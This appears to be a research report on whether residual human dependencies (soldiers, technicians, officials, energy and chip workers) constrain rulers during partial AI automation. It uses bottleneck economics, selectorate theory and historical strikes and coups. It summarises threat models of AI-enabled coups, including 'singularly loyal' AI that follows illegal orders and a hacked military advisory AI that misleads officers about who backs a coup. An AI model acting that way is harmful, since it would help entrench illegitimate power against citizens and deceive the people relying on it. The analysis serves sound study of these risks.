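# Human dependencies that persist while AI only partly automates enforcement and production

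## Why rulers need other people, and what partial automation leaves in place

Every government, however few people lead it, depends on the work and consent of many others. Soldiers and police officers enforce its orders, officials collect its taxes and run its offices, and workers produce the goods and revenue that the rest depends on. Any of these people can refuse, and this has always constrained rulers. Some researchers argue that artificial intelligence (AI) could end this dependence. If machines could fight, administer and produce as well as people do, whoever controlled them could take power and keep it with almost no human help.

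Hardly anyone expects machines to take over all of this work at once. Realistically, there will be years of partial automation, in which machines do some of the tasks in enforcement or production and people do the rest. A police force is partly automated when software picks a face out of camera footage and officers make the arrest. During those years a would-be ruler would still need some armed personnel, engineers, officials, staff for data centres (the buildings that house the computers AI runs on), energy workers, chip makers and suppliers abroad. A residual dependence is a need for human work or consent that remains after AI has taken over part of a task, an institution or an economy. People disagree about whether these dependences would protect anyone against a seizure of power, and the disagreement goes back to a much older idea about what power consists of.

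### Power as obedience

In his *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*, written around 1550, Étienne de La Boétie argued that one man can dominate thousands because they supply everything he uses against them, including the eyes that spy on them and the hands that strike them. If they stopped serving, he thought, the tyrant would fall without anyone attacking him. They keep serving, he argued, because a great many of them have a stake in his rule. Five or six confidants profit from the tyrant, six hundred people profit from the confidants, six thousand from the six hundred, and so on down.

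In his essay "Of the First Principles of Government" (1741), David Hume argued that because the governed always have force on their side, governors have only opinion to support them. By opinion he meant people's beliefs about their own interest and about who has a right to rule. Hume applied this to despots too. A Roman emperor could drive his unarmed subjects like animals, but he had to lead his Praetorian guards as men, through their opinions. On this view, the number of people whose consent a ruler needs can shrink to one armed corps but not to zero.

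The American political scientist Gene Sharp built a theory of resistance on the same idea in *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973). He argued that every source of a ruler's power depends on cooperation, which people can withdraw through strikes, boycotts and disobedience. These sources include perceived authority, the number of people who obey, their skills, material resources and the capacity to punish, which depends on people willing to carry out the punishment.

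However, one person's refusal achieves little, and each person has to guess what the others will do. *The Law of Constitutional Capture*, an article on how leaders turn constitutional government to their own ends, finds the same problem in the law itself, where officials follow the basic rule that settles what counts as law, and who counts as a leader, because they expect other officials to follow it. An official who believes that everyone else will go along has little reason to refuse alone.

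In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the values the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, the company observes that illegitimate rulers have needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and citizens, and that advanced AI could make those people unnecessary. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate rule has required, and to refuse to help, even when the request comes from Anthropic. This would restore the possibility of refusal that automation threatens to remove, but it would not protect people from a ruler whose AI systems come from a developer with other intentions.

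### The case that AI could end the dependence

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) give the argument in detail in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report from the research organisation Forethought. Like Hume, they start by observing that even dictators rely on others. Military power is spread across many personnel, administrative power across many employees, and economic power across a whole workforce. They then imagine AI that surpasses the best human experts in the skills that matter for seizing power (weapons development, strategy, public administration, persuasion, hacking) and can control robots able to do the work of soldiers and manual labourers.

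A leader has to earn and keep human soldiers' allegiance. An AI system, on their account, could be "singularly loyal", following one person or a small group even when the orders are illegal. The argument is that if such systems replaced soldiers, no one in the ranks could refuse to fire. If they replaced officials, the leader would have far more capacity to watch, censor and prosecute opponents, and if they replaced workers, a general strike would not stop production. Once in power, the leader could replace even the allies who helped to carry out the coup, and so would owe nothing to anyone.

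Could there be enough machines for this? Davidson and colleagues offer a rough calculation. They take an estimate that the largest AI company will command about 10²³ computing operations per second by 2030, and estimates that a human brain performs the equivalent of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI became as efficient as the brain, operation for operation, then

10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10⁶, and 10²³ ÷ 10¹³ = 10¹⁰,

so one company could run between a million and ten billion human-equivalent copies. The range is enormous because nobody knows the brain's figure to within a factor of ten thousand. The calculation also covers thinking only. For physical work the three authors cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to operate and might come to cost less than $1 once production scales up, and they grant that robots able to match people at every task would need significant technical progress.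 On their own numbers, then, a ruler might have abundant artificial officials well before having abundant artificial electricians.

*Extreme power concentration*, a survey of the problem by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives some sense of what an AI workforce would displace. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and running Amazon takes about 1.5 million. Anyone who wants to do something on that scale has had to convince a great many people that it is good, or at least tolerable, which would be unnecessary with an AI workforce.

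Davidson and colleagues concede that "full automation won't happen overnight". They still expect extensive automation in the most important institutions, because competition will push armies and AI companies towards it and a head of state may want staff who do not resign. In a footnote, they add that automation will probably arrive gradually, but the *ability* to replace human workers could enable a coup before the replacement has happened. This weakens the hope placed in a slow transition more than anything in their main text, and it seems right. A technician whom an employer could replace next month has much less bargaining power than one whom nobody can replace, even if both still have jobs today. Counting the people who still have jobs would therefore overstate how much a ruler depends on them. Davidson and colleagues also argue that a ruler need not automate a whole army, since a small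 force may suffice.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a more cautious version of this argument in his 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He writes that a fully automated drone army could obey unlawful orders, whereas professionally trained humans are "more likely to object". Human soldiers have carried out many unlawful orders, so a state that automated its army would lose a chance of refusal, and that chance varies from army to army.

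### States that drift away from their citizens

States' dependence on people can weaken without anyone intending it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states have served human interests tolerably well because they could not function without human participation. Elections are the visible part of that participation, but states have also relied on citizens for the more basic needs of labour, taxes and military service. Following the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, the paper credits this reliance with much of the growth of responsive institutions. A state that wants a skilled workforce pays for schools, and one that wants a motivated army extends political rights.

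They describe two ways in which the security forces tie a government to its people. The government cannot do too much harm to the part of the population it recruits from, because the forces might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Members of the forces can also refuse particular orders, individually or as whole organisations. They note that even a totalitarian state has to find human agents for its police. Removing those agents would weaken both ties.

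Their historical comparison is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes on its citizens. Governments of this kind need the public less and answer to it less, but they still spend part of the income on keeping the army and the social elite loyal. That makes the rentier state a fair but discouraging analogue for partial automation, because a ruler who needs fewer people can afford to pay each of them more, and a small, well-paid group may be the least likely to refuse orders.

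Kulveit and colleagues also sketch a simple economic model, drawing on simulations by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. AI takes over tasks until, after a fixed time, none remains for people. Wages rise at first, and the usual explanation is that people become more productive at the tasks machines cannot yet do. Wages then collapse before automation is complete. The curve illustrates an assumption and is not based on measurements. If it is roughly right, the economic value of human work would not be a steady safeguard through the transition, because it would be high early on but could vanish while some human tasks still remained. Wages are also an imperfect sign of political strength, because a highly paid worker can still have no way to stop a ruler.

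Davidson and colleagues treat partial automation mostly as a stage on the way to the danger, although they allow that a coup could happen during it. Kulveit and colleagues think it is already part of the harm, because each task that moves to machines slightly weakens the state's reason to care about the people who used to do it. Evidence that a ruler would still need human soldiers in some future year would count against a sudden seizure of power in that year, but much less against the gradual loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

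### The argument from remaining dependence

Writers on AI use some political terms loosely, so these terms need defining before the opposing case can be put properly. A coup is an illegal seizure of state power by a small group, usually from within the state, as when soldiers in Dahomey (now Benin) deposed President Christophe Soglo in 1967. In an executive coup, someone who already holds office seizes unlawful powers. Alberto Fujimori, the elected president of Peru, did this in 1992 when he shut down the country's Congress with the army behind him. Democratic backsliding is slower, and much of it may be legal. People who came to power lawfully remove the checks on government one by one, as Hungary's governing party did after 2010 when it used its large majority to rewrite the constitution and curb the constitutional court.

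Entrenchment is the process by which a ruler makes removal from power very unlikely, for instance by abolishing term limits and putting relatives in command of every garrison near the capital. Backsliding can occur without entrenchment. Poland's Law and Justice party weakened the courts after 2015 but still lost office after the 2023 election. A base rate is how often an event has happened in a defined group of past cases. If 5 of 100 countries suffered a coup in some decade, the base rate for that group is 5 per cent per decade, and a forecaster with no other information would start from that figure.

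With these terms the argument that the transition will be safer than it looks runs as follows.

1. While automation is partial, a would-be ruler still needs armed personnel, engineers and officials, data-centre and energy staff, chip makers and foreign suppliers.
2. Because the ruler needs these people, they can refuse, and their refusal can stop a seizure of power or undo it.
3. Both of these things remain true through the critical years, when AI is already strong enough to help someone seize power.
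4. So the rates at which coups and entrenchment have happened in the past remain a good guide to the risk in those years.

The first premise is a factual claim about particular jobs, and whether it is true probably varies from job to job. This report tests it group by group in the sections on soldiers, police and weapon operators; engineers and officials; data centres and energy; chip making; and foreign suppliers.

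Premise 2, that needed people can refuse to some effect, seems the weakest. Hume's Praetorians show that a ruler may need a group badly and still keep its support for years. Davidson and colleagues also imagine a case in which people keep their posts but their power to refuse comes to nothing. Most officers in an army rely on one AI system for advice, and a few conspirators hack it so that it tells everyone the rest of the military already backs the coup. Each soldier could still refuse, but all of them believe the others have joined. The scenario is hypothetical, but the conspirators need no robots, because they manipulate the expectations on which officials' obedience rests. Two sections take up this premise, covering when being needed gives people power and what happened when soldiers and essential workers refused.

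How long the dependence lasts (premise 3) depends partly on how fast technology advances. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to do research would probably drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. At that pace, three years of partial automation would include about thirty years of ordinary technical change, so a dependence that looks durable at today's pace could be brief. Progress would be slower where research needs long or costly experiments, so some physical dependences might outlast the clerical ones. The sections on one-time and continuous help, on when machines could build and maintain themselves, and on laws and contracts that keep people involved also bear on this premise.

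The conclusion also assumes that other influences on coup rates stay much the same. Besides the need for cooperative soldiers, those rates depend on how stable a society is, how its government raises money and how much of its legal power it has the staff to use. Davidson and colleagues expect AI to change all three while armies still use human soldiers. Mass job losses could bring turmoil, taxes on AI companies could replace taxes on citizens, and cheap AI labour could let a leader use powers that previously went unused for lack of staff. Past rates could therefore mislead even if premises 1 to 3 are all true. A forecast would also depend heavily on which past cases the forecaster counts, since, as 80,000 Hours notes, mature democracies have almost never had coups. The section on historical base rates covers both problems.

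## When being needed gives people power over a ruler

The case for a safer transition requires that the people a ruler depends on have leverage, the power that comes from being able to withhold something the ruler needs. Dependence alone does not produce leverage, since slave owners depended on their slaves for almost everything and mostly got what they needed.

In a hypothetical case, a president cancels an election and enforces the decision with police drones. Machines fly the drones, choose their routes and repair them, but ten human technicians still keep the command network running. The president's dependence on the technicians gives them leverage only if five things are true.

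1. Their work is a bottleneck task, meaning that the whole operation stops without it, however well everything else goes. If the drones can patrol alone when the network is down, a walkout is only a nuisance.
2. Replacements are scarce. Retired technicians, foreign contractors or a better AI model could all end the scarcity.
3. They can coordinate. Each has to believe that enough of the others will refuse, and they have to establish this before the president hears of it.
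4. They are willing to refuse despite threats to their jobs, their freedom and their families.
5. The president's reserves, such as spare parts, stand-in staff and money, run out before the technicians' resolve does.

Each of these conditions could plausibly hold without all five holding together. If each had an independent 70 per cent chance of holding, all five would hold only about 17 per cent of the time (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). In practice the conditions are linked, and the links can make them either more or less likely to hold together. Skills that take years to learn make people hard to replace and keep their numbers low enough for them to know one another, which helps with conditions 2 and 3. But the same scarcity gives a ruler good reason to pay them lavishly or guard them closely.

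### Bottleneck tasks

In the simplest economic account of a bottleneck, output equals the smallest of its inputs:

Y = min(X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ).

Suppose each patrol needs an aircraft, a charged battery and a slot on the command network. With 500 aircraft, 400 batteries and 60 slots, the police can fly 60 patrols, and buying more aircraft would not allow any more. If the technicians who run the network shut it down, no patrols can fly. Economists call this kind of production, in which the scarcest input limits output, a Leontief structure.

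Production is seldom quite so rigid, because a shortage of one thing can partly be made up with more of another. Economists measure how easily this happens with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, a study of automation and growth in the United States, combine tasks with the formula

Y = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1)),

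and set σ below one. Every task is then what they call a weak link. Even if machines performed all the other tasks in infinite quantity, output could not exceed the amount of the one that remained scarce.

Leverage depends heavily on σ. Suppose machines do one task and people do another. If σ is 0.5, the formula reduces to 1/Y = 1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂, and output is zero when people stop work, however good the machines are. If σ is 2, the tasks substitute for each other fairly well. When the machines produce 100 units and the people 1, output is (√100 + √1)² = 121. A complete strike lowers it to 100, a loss of 17 per cent, and that percentage shrinks as the machines improve.

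Jones and Tonetti offer historical evidence for weak links. They estimate that if American businesses had gone on automating only the tasks they had already automated by 1950, 87 per cent of productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened. When machines improve only on a fixed set of tasks, the tasks that people still do soon limit output. The estimate is preliminary, and it relies on ChatGPT to identify which tasks firms automated in each year, a step Jones and Tonetti call "heroic". It also describes a whole economy over decades. A single operation over a few weeks probably comes closer to the rigid minimum, where the weakest task sets total output, because nobody has time to redesign the work. That favours people who refuse suddenly.

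In Jones and Tonetti's model, tasks cannot easily replace one another, but *within* each task a machine can replace a person completely. The command network may therefore stay essential for ever, even though its technicians stop being essential once a program can run it.

Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up its risks, because damage to one link can do great harm. His example is someone using AI to hack the financial system. A strike by a few essential workers does damage in the same way, as would a ruler's attack on one essential part of the opposition, such as its communications.

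What counts as a bottleneck also depends on the purpose. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025), which studies an economy where computers can do every job, calls work a bottleneck if output cannot grow without limit unless the amount of that work, or the value of one more unit of it, also grows without limit. Its examples include energy production, logistics, scientific research, national security and policing. It classes judicial work as "supplementary", meaning that an economy could grow while the amount of that work stayed fixed. For a president clinging to office, however, a court's refusal to certify his decree might matter within a week, while he could stay in power through a year without research.

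### Why the last human tasks gain value, and how they lose it

While people hold a bottleneck, progress elsewhere makes their work more valuable. In the earlier case where σ is 0.5, if people and machines each produce one unit, output is 0.5, and a small increase in human work raises output at a rate of 0.25 per unit. If the machines improve tenfold, output rises to 0.91 and the rate to 0.83, more than three times what it was. The human task's share of the total value rises from 50 to 91 per cent, although people still produce one unit.

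The economist Michael Kremer reached a similar result in 1993 with his O-ring model, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In the model, one failed step ruins the product, so making any step more reliable raises the value of getting the others right. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), a review of social science research, quotes David Autor's application of this to automation: when machines make some steps cheaper or more reliable, the remaining human links are worth more. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add that workers who hand some tasks to machines can give the remaining ones more attention. Because the qualities of the tasks multiply, labour income can rise under partial automation. They conclude that counting the tasks in a job that AI can do will overstate how many workers it displaces.

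The stage these results describe can end abruptly. In Restrepo's model, when computing power is plentiful but nobody yet knows how to automate a task, the people with the last unautomated skill earn a premium for its scarcity. Once someone works out how to automate it, their wage drops immediately to the cost of the computing power that could do the same work. When computing power is scarce, the change is gradual. A ruler in a rich state would presumably give priority in computing power to the tasks that kept him in office, so the people he depends on may face the abrupt change.

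The end point of Restrepo's model separates wages from leverage very clearly. Before full automation, computing power and labour multiply each other, so that withdrawing all labour could bring output to zero. Afterwards they add. If all work is bottleneck work, output becomes

Y = A × (Q + H),

where Q is the economy's computing power, H is the computing power it would take to replicate all human work, and A converts computing power into output. People still earn wages, since their work saves computing power, and total wages do not fall below their earlier level so long as computing power and skill are the only scarce inputs. But if Q were a thousand times H, a strike by every worker on Earth would cut output by about a tenth of 1 per cent. Restrepo's own phrase is that "we would not be missed".

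A job can also disappear before machines do it better than people. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps, where AI can carry out several neighbouring steps as one chain. A firm may then give AI a step that people do better, because keeping a person in the middle would break the chain. In the paper's data, AI is more likely to carry out a step when it also carries out the neighbouring ones, which fits the model. Gans and Goldfarb likewise find that firms may have to adopt automation in bundles even when the technology improves smoothly. The president might therefore replace the ten technicians with an inferior system just because it connects easily to the machines on either side. Fear that the technicians might refuse him would give him another reason, which the firms in these models do not have.

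Some economists expect people to remain a bottleneck. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues, against Restrepo, that the true limit on growth is the cost of having people verify what AI produces. That may be right, but the need for verification gives people little leverage over a ruler in a crisis. An operation that loses its checkers continues, with errors accumulating, and a president trying to stay in power through the month may accept those errors.

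Physical work looks more promising as a source of bargaining power. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) extends Restrepo's model to essential tasks in the physical world. If computing power grows without limit, human labour persists in physical work only if at least one essential task cannot be automated with any amount of computing power. If computing power stays finite, human labour can persist because automating such a task takes too much of it. The finite case is the realistic one for a transition of a few years, so technicians who work with tools may keep their bargaining power longer than analysts.

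### Forced labour

The argument so far depends on people being able to ask for more when their work becomes more valuable. The main counterexample is the Soviet prison laboratories, known as *sharashki*. The secret police arrested the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev in 1937 and put him in charge of a team of fellow prisoners, which designed the Tu-2 bomber. Sergei Korolev, who later led the Soviet space programme, joined the team as a prisoner after working in the Kolyma gold mines. The state badly wanted this work and had few people who could do it, yet it kept them as prisoners.

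Because their skills were scarce, these prisoners had better food and warmer rooms than prisoners in the camps, and the authorities freed Tupolev in 1941. But they had no say over the government that held them. They lived under guard, which made organising dangerous, and they knew they could be punished for refusing to work. In *The First Circle*, the novel Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn based on his time working in one of these laboratories, the hero turns down a transfer to cryptographic work and goes back to the camps. The state could also wait out a refusal, because a bomber takes years to design and losing a month would have done the air force little harm.

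Forced labour therefore undermines the claim that people a ruler needs can refuse effectively, including the highly skilled workers on whom much of the hope for a slow transition rests. But someone has to guard the prisoners, so the ruler comes to depend on guards instead of engineers. A prisoner who dares not refuse can still work slowly or badly, and where the value of a product depends on multiplying the quality of each step, as in the O-ring model, one careless weld can spoil the rest. The Soviet state also already had an enormous police apparatus, whereas a president who seized power in a democracy would need to build one from recruits who could decline to join.

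Partial automation could lower all of these costs. Cameras and software could do much of the guarding, and AI could inspect each piece of work as a prisoner finished it. If supervision is easier to automate than the supervised work, coercing skilled people would become cheaper while rulers still needed them.

### Smaller groups and larger payments

Most rulers reward people who cooperate as well as threatening those who don't. Selectorate theory concerns how many people a ruler has to reward. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) distinguishes two groups. The selectorate (S) is everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition (W) is the smallest set of people whose support the leader needs to stay in power. When W is large, leaders do best by providing public goods that benefit everyone,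 such as roads and courts. When W is small, they concentrate on private rewards for their supporters.

Suppose a ruler has $1 billion a year to spend on loyalty and needs 100,000 officers and officials, so each gets $10,000. If automation cuts the number needed to 1,000, each could get $1 million. The ruler could also halve the budget and still pay each of them fifty times as much as before.

As Belgium's constitutional monarch, Leopold II had to work with a parliament. In the Congo, which he held as a private possession during the same reign, he needed little more than a small circle of henchmen and the Force Publique, the army that enforced his rule, and he plundered the country.

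Bottleneck economics and selectorate theory are compatible, although they seem to conflict. As automation proceeds, the remaining workers can demand more, and the ruler can more easily afford to meet their demands. The technicians in the drone case might use their bargaining power to win very large salaries, but the voters whose election the president cancelled would gain nothing from this. To help those voters, the technicians would have to keep refusing better and better offers, which takes conviction as well as bargaining power.

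Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues argue that the larger the selectorate is, the more current supporters fear being left out of the next leader's coalition. If a challenger will choose 1,000 supporters from a million candidates, a supporter who helps bring down the incumbent has perhaps a one in a thousand chance of a place in the new coalition. This fear creates a norm of loyalty, so the leader can survive while doing less for everyone.

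The theory concerns people who choose leaders, but one can extend it to people with skills. If the pool of candidates for an essential post is huge, as it may be for an ordinary guard, automation makes each person in the post easier to frighten. If only forty people can run the command network and the president needs ten, each of them knows that any successor would want them too, so they have much less to fear from a change of ruler. Being hard to replace therefore makes a walkout more damaging and disloyalty less risky.

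### Guards strong enough to be a threat

Armed people can remove a ruler as well as refuse to help him, which gives them a power that engineers lack. This creates what political scientists call the guardianship dilemma, in which a force strong enough to protect a government is also strong enough to overthrow it, and weakening the force enough to prevent a coup may leave the government unprotected. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) cites figures showing that more than two-thirds of the unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002 were coups.

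McMahon and Slantchev nevertheless think the dilemma, as scholars usually state it, rests on a mistake. A general who seizes power also inherits the state's enemies. In their model an army has strength *s*, which combines its commander's competence with its resources. The ruler's own defences have strength 1, and the outside threat, which may be foreign or domestic, has strength *T*. A coup succeeds with probability s/(s + 1), and the army then defeats the threat with probability s/(s + T). A general who stays loyal keeps his existing benefits, *b*, if the army wins, and one who takes over gets everything, which counts as 1, if both fights go well. Attempting a coup costs *c*. Comparing the two, the general stays loyal when

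T ≥ (s/c) × [s/(s + 1) − b − c].

Suppose, for illustration, that s is 4, b is 0.3 and c is 0.1. The general then stays loyal only if the threat is at least 16, four times the strength of his own army. If the ruler raises the general's benefits to 0.6, that minimum falls to 4. If the ruler halves the army's strength instead, it falls to about 5.3. So a ruler can secure loyalty by granting privileges, or by keeping the army weak and accepting a greater risk from the enemy. When everyone knows the size of the threat, coups never happen in the model, because the ruler always grants enough privileges or keeps the army weak enough to prevent them.

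Coups do happen, but McMahon and Slantchev attribute them to unequal information, which makes a ruler's ignorance of the threat he faces more dangerous to him than his need for a strong army. Generals usually know more than rulers about the enemy. A ruler who overestimates the threat builds up the army, and the general, knowing that the enemy is weak, turns on him. A ruler who underestimates it keeps an army that is loyal but too weak to meet the threat.

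With partial automation, a few officers could command many machines, giving each officer more strength and making disloyalty more tempting. But the ruler could keep an automated force of his own in reserve. This would be a new form of counterbalancing, in which rulers use presidential guards or militarised police to check the army. Coups succeed less often against rulers who do this, according to Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions about How to Prevent Coups D’état*, a feature on the political scientist Erica De Bruin's research. AI could also narrow the generals' information advantage if it analysed sensor data for the president directly, or widen it if it reported only to the generals.

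Guards can also be disloyal by doing nothing. Paine argues in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that a military may decline to put down an uprising. Competent armies often survive a change of regime intact, so their officers have less reason to save the ruler. This kind of disloyalty fits the hopeful argument better, because soldiers only have to stay in barracks. But it works only if there is an uprising and the ruler has no machines that could put it down instead.

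### How refusals add up

Suppose the ten technicians decide separately whether to refuse, that each does so with probability 0.2, and that the network fails if at least three refuse. The chance that it fails is one minus the chance of zero, one or two refusals:

1 − (0.8¹⁰ + 10 × 0.2 × 0.8⁹ + 45 × 0.2² × 0.8⁸) = 1 − (0.107 + 0.268 + 0.302) ≈ 0.32.

If a ruler screens the technicians so that each has only a 5 per cent chance of refusing, the chance of failure falls to about 1 per cent. The other rows of this table use the same calculation, and all the numbers are invented.

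| People involved | Refusals that stop the operation | Each person's chance of refusing | Chance that the operation fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 0.2 | 32% |
| 10, after screening | 3 | 0.05 | 1% |
| 10, with no slack at all | 1 | 0.2 | 89% |
| 15, five of them trained spares | 8 | 0.2 | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 300 | 0.2 | less than one in a trillion |
| 1,000, reacting to a shared event | 300 | 0.2 on average | 20% |

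The third and fourth rows show how much depends on the ruler's preparations. With no slack, a single refusal is enough to cause failure, and failure is likely. Five trained spares make failure very unlikely, even though nobody has become more loyal. Training spares may also be easier than screening. If one in five candidates would refuse, even a screen that never rejects a loyal candidate has to catch about four in five of the refusers to bring the rate down to one in twenty. Some of the refusers may not know how they would react to an order to help shoot protesters.

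Screening for loyalty may also reduce competence. Paine's *Crafting the Dictator's Military* describes the trade-off that scholars usually see between a loyal military and an efficient one. McMahon and Slantchev disagree that rulers should choose incompetent officers for their loyalty. In their model, a ruler always does better to hire the most competent person available and limit the resources that person controls. For the president, this would mean keeping his best technicians and making sure that none of them held all the passwords.

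Large numbers give little protection when people decide separately. If 1,000 people each refuse with probability 0.2, about 200 will refuse, and chance will almost never move that figure by more than a few dozen, so a threshold of 300 is out of reach. An event that reaches everyone together can change this. Suppose there is a one in five chance that footage of drones firing on a crowd gets out, and that each person refuses with probability 0.6 if it does and 0.1 if it does not. The average is still 0.2 (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1), but the operation now fails about 20 per cent of the time, because refusals go far past 300 whenever the footage appears. For the group of ten, the same event makes little difference, lowering the chance of failure from about 32 per cent to 25.

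Automation that shrinks a workforce from 1,000 to ten therefore both hurts and helps the ruler. A few uncoordinated refusals can stop the work of ten people, whereas a thousand have to act together to stop theirs. But a ruler can screen and watch ten people far more closely than a thousand, pay them better, and train replacements for all of them.

A ruler who depends on a large workforce has most to gain from preventing its members from communicating. In *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith argue that leaders facing a threat of revolution either restrict freedom of assembly and information, which makes it harder for opponents to organise, or appease them with more public goods. The choice depends partly on where the government's revenue comes from. A president with 1,000 essential workers can tolerate 200 isolated refusals, but footage of them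 could bring him down, so he has more reason to cut off the workers' phones than to change their minds.

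## What happened when essential workers and soldiers refused

A general strike ended a military coup in Germany in 1920 within a week. In 1981 most of America's air traffic controllers walked out, President Ronald Reagan fired them, and planes kept flying. Both groups did work that seemed essential. People have leverage when their work is a bottleneck, replacements are scarce, they can coordinate, they are willing to refuse, and they can hold out longer than the ruler's reserves last. The cases in the table differ in which of these conditions held. Several of the head counts are rough.

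| Case | Who refused | How long | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kapp Putsch, Germany, 1920 | Up to 12 million workers, and senior officials in Berlin | 5 days | The coup's leaders gave up |
| Ulster Workers' Council strike, Northern Ireland, 1974 | Power-station workers, then much of the workforce, partly under threat | 14 days | The elected government resigned |
| Iranian revolution, 1978–79 | About 37,000 oil workers, later many soldiers | About four months, with a break | The Shah left and the monarchy fell |
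| Soviet coup, August 1991 | A few hundred special-forces soldiers and some army units | 3 days | The coup collapsed |
| US air traffic controllers, 1981 | About 13,000 of some 17,000 controllers | 2 days before the sackings | The government replaced them |
| British miners, 1984–85 | About 140,000 miners at the start | Almost a year | The union went back without a deal |
| Venezuelan oil strike, 2002–03 | Managers, engineers and tanker crews of the state oil company | About two months | President Hugo Chávez stayed and sacked some 18,000 staff |
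| Civil disobedience in Myanmar, from 2021 | Several hundred thousand public employees | Months, then dwindling | The army stayed in power and a civil war began |

Only the German, Soviet and Myanmar cases were refusals to cooperate with a coup. The Ulster strikers brought down an elected government, the Venezuelans were trying to force out an elected president, and the controllers and miners were in disputes over pay and pit closures. These cases are still useful evidence about leverage, because workers' ability to shut down a power station doesn't depend on who is in office or on the workers' own politics.

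### Refusals that worked

On 13 March 1920 a brigade of marines, which the German government had ordered to disband, marched into Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing official, as chancellor. The regular army would not fight for the elected ministers, who fled, eventually to Stuttgart. A call for a general strike went out in the names of the Social Democratic ministers, and the trade unions took it up. Within two days Berlin had no trams, gas or electricity. Senior civil servants would not take Kapp's orders, and the central bank would not pay out money on his signature. On 17 March he gave up.

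All five conditions held. Kapp had soldiers but nobody to run a city, and he had no supplies to last while he looked for replacements. Coordination was also unusually easy because the lawful government was still free in Stuttgart. Officials in Berlin could keep obeying it, which took less courage than starting a rebellion, and many of those who did were conservatives with little attachment to the republic.

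Soldiers' willingness to refuse orders depends a great deal on whom they are told to shoot. The soldiers had refused to fire on mutinous comrades, but when workers in the Ruhr took up arms during the strike and kept fighting after it ended, the restored government sent troops against them, including a marine brigade that had backed Kapp. The troops killed more than a thousand people.

The Ulster Workers' Council, a loyalist group that opposed sharing power with Irish nationalists, began a strike on 15 May 1974. Most people went to work on the first day, but paramilitaries then used roadblocks and threats to keep them at home. The power station workers were decisive, above all those at Ballylumford, which supplied most of Northern Ireland's electricity and had an overwhelmingly Protestant workforce. They reduced output in steps, and the British army had too few engineers to run the stations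 without them. When troops took over petrol supplies, the strikers threatened a complete shutdown. Brian Faulkner, the head of the power-sharing government, resigned the next day, less than five months after taking office.

A fairly small group did most of the damage here, as the economics of bottlenecks would suggest. But armed men supported them, and the only government with troops to oppose them was in London, where no minister's job depended on the result.

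In the autumn of 1978, a strike by oil workers in Iran cut production from about 6 million barrels a day to about 1.5 million. In November the Shah appointed a military government, which sent troops to the oilfields and threatened to dismiss strikers. Output recovered for some weeks, but the workers walked out again in December. Ayatollah Khomeini, the exiled cleric who led the opposition, then sent a committee to ask them to pump enough for households, so the opposition was now deciding who got fuel.

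It is hard to say how much the oil strike achieved by itself, because millions of people were also marching and conscripts were deserting. The Shah left in January 1979, air force technicians mutinied in February, and on 11 February the generals declared the army neutral, which ended the old government within hours. The government had managed to force strikers back to work only while soldiers were there to do it.

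The Soviet case involved far fewer people. On 19 August 1991 a committee that included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, the security service, detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, elected president of Russia two months earlier, held out in the Russian parliament building. The KGB's Alpha group was to lead an assault on the building in the early hours of 21 August. Alpha's officers expected a massacre and did not attack. Accounts differ on whether they refused a formal order or only made clear that they would. Some army commanders also stalled, and in the morning the defence minister withdrew the troops.

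Alpha was a small, elite and carefully selected unit, the kind a ruler would expect to be most loyal. That January it had stormed the television tower in Vilnius, killing fourteen people, and the leadership in Moscow had then disowned the operation, so the officers had good reason to expect to be blamed again. Their refusal is some evidence against the idea that rulers can rely on a few well-treated guards. But the officers only had to hold back for one night, and they had someone else to obey because the committee had failed to arrest Yeltsin.

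### Refusals that failed

The American air traffic controllers seemed to meet most of the conditions. Their skills took years to learn, and over two-thirds of them struck together although federal law forbade it. But the government had planned for a strike. Supervisors, controllers who stayed at work and military staff ran the towers, and airlines cut their schedules, which kept the system running, though badly. Reagan fired more than 11,000 strikers, and rebuilding the workforce took most of a decade. A task that limits full output may not prevent a government from providing half the normal service, which it may be able to tolerate, and a ruler defending his own position would presumably accept even less.

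Coal stocks decided much of the outcome of the 1984 British miners' strike. In February 1981, Margaret Thatcher's government had dropped a plan to close pits when the miners threatened to strike, partly because coal stocks were low. It then let stocks build up at power stations and prepared to burn more oil. The miners struck in March 1984, as demand for heating was falling, and Britain got through the following winter without power cuts. Most Nottinghamshire miners also kept working, because their union had not held a national ballot. The same government faced the same union in 1981 and 1984, so the comparison is close to a natural experiment, and the clearest change was in the reserves.

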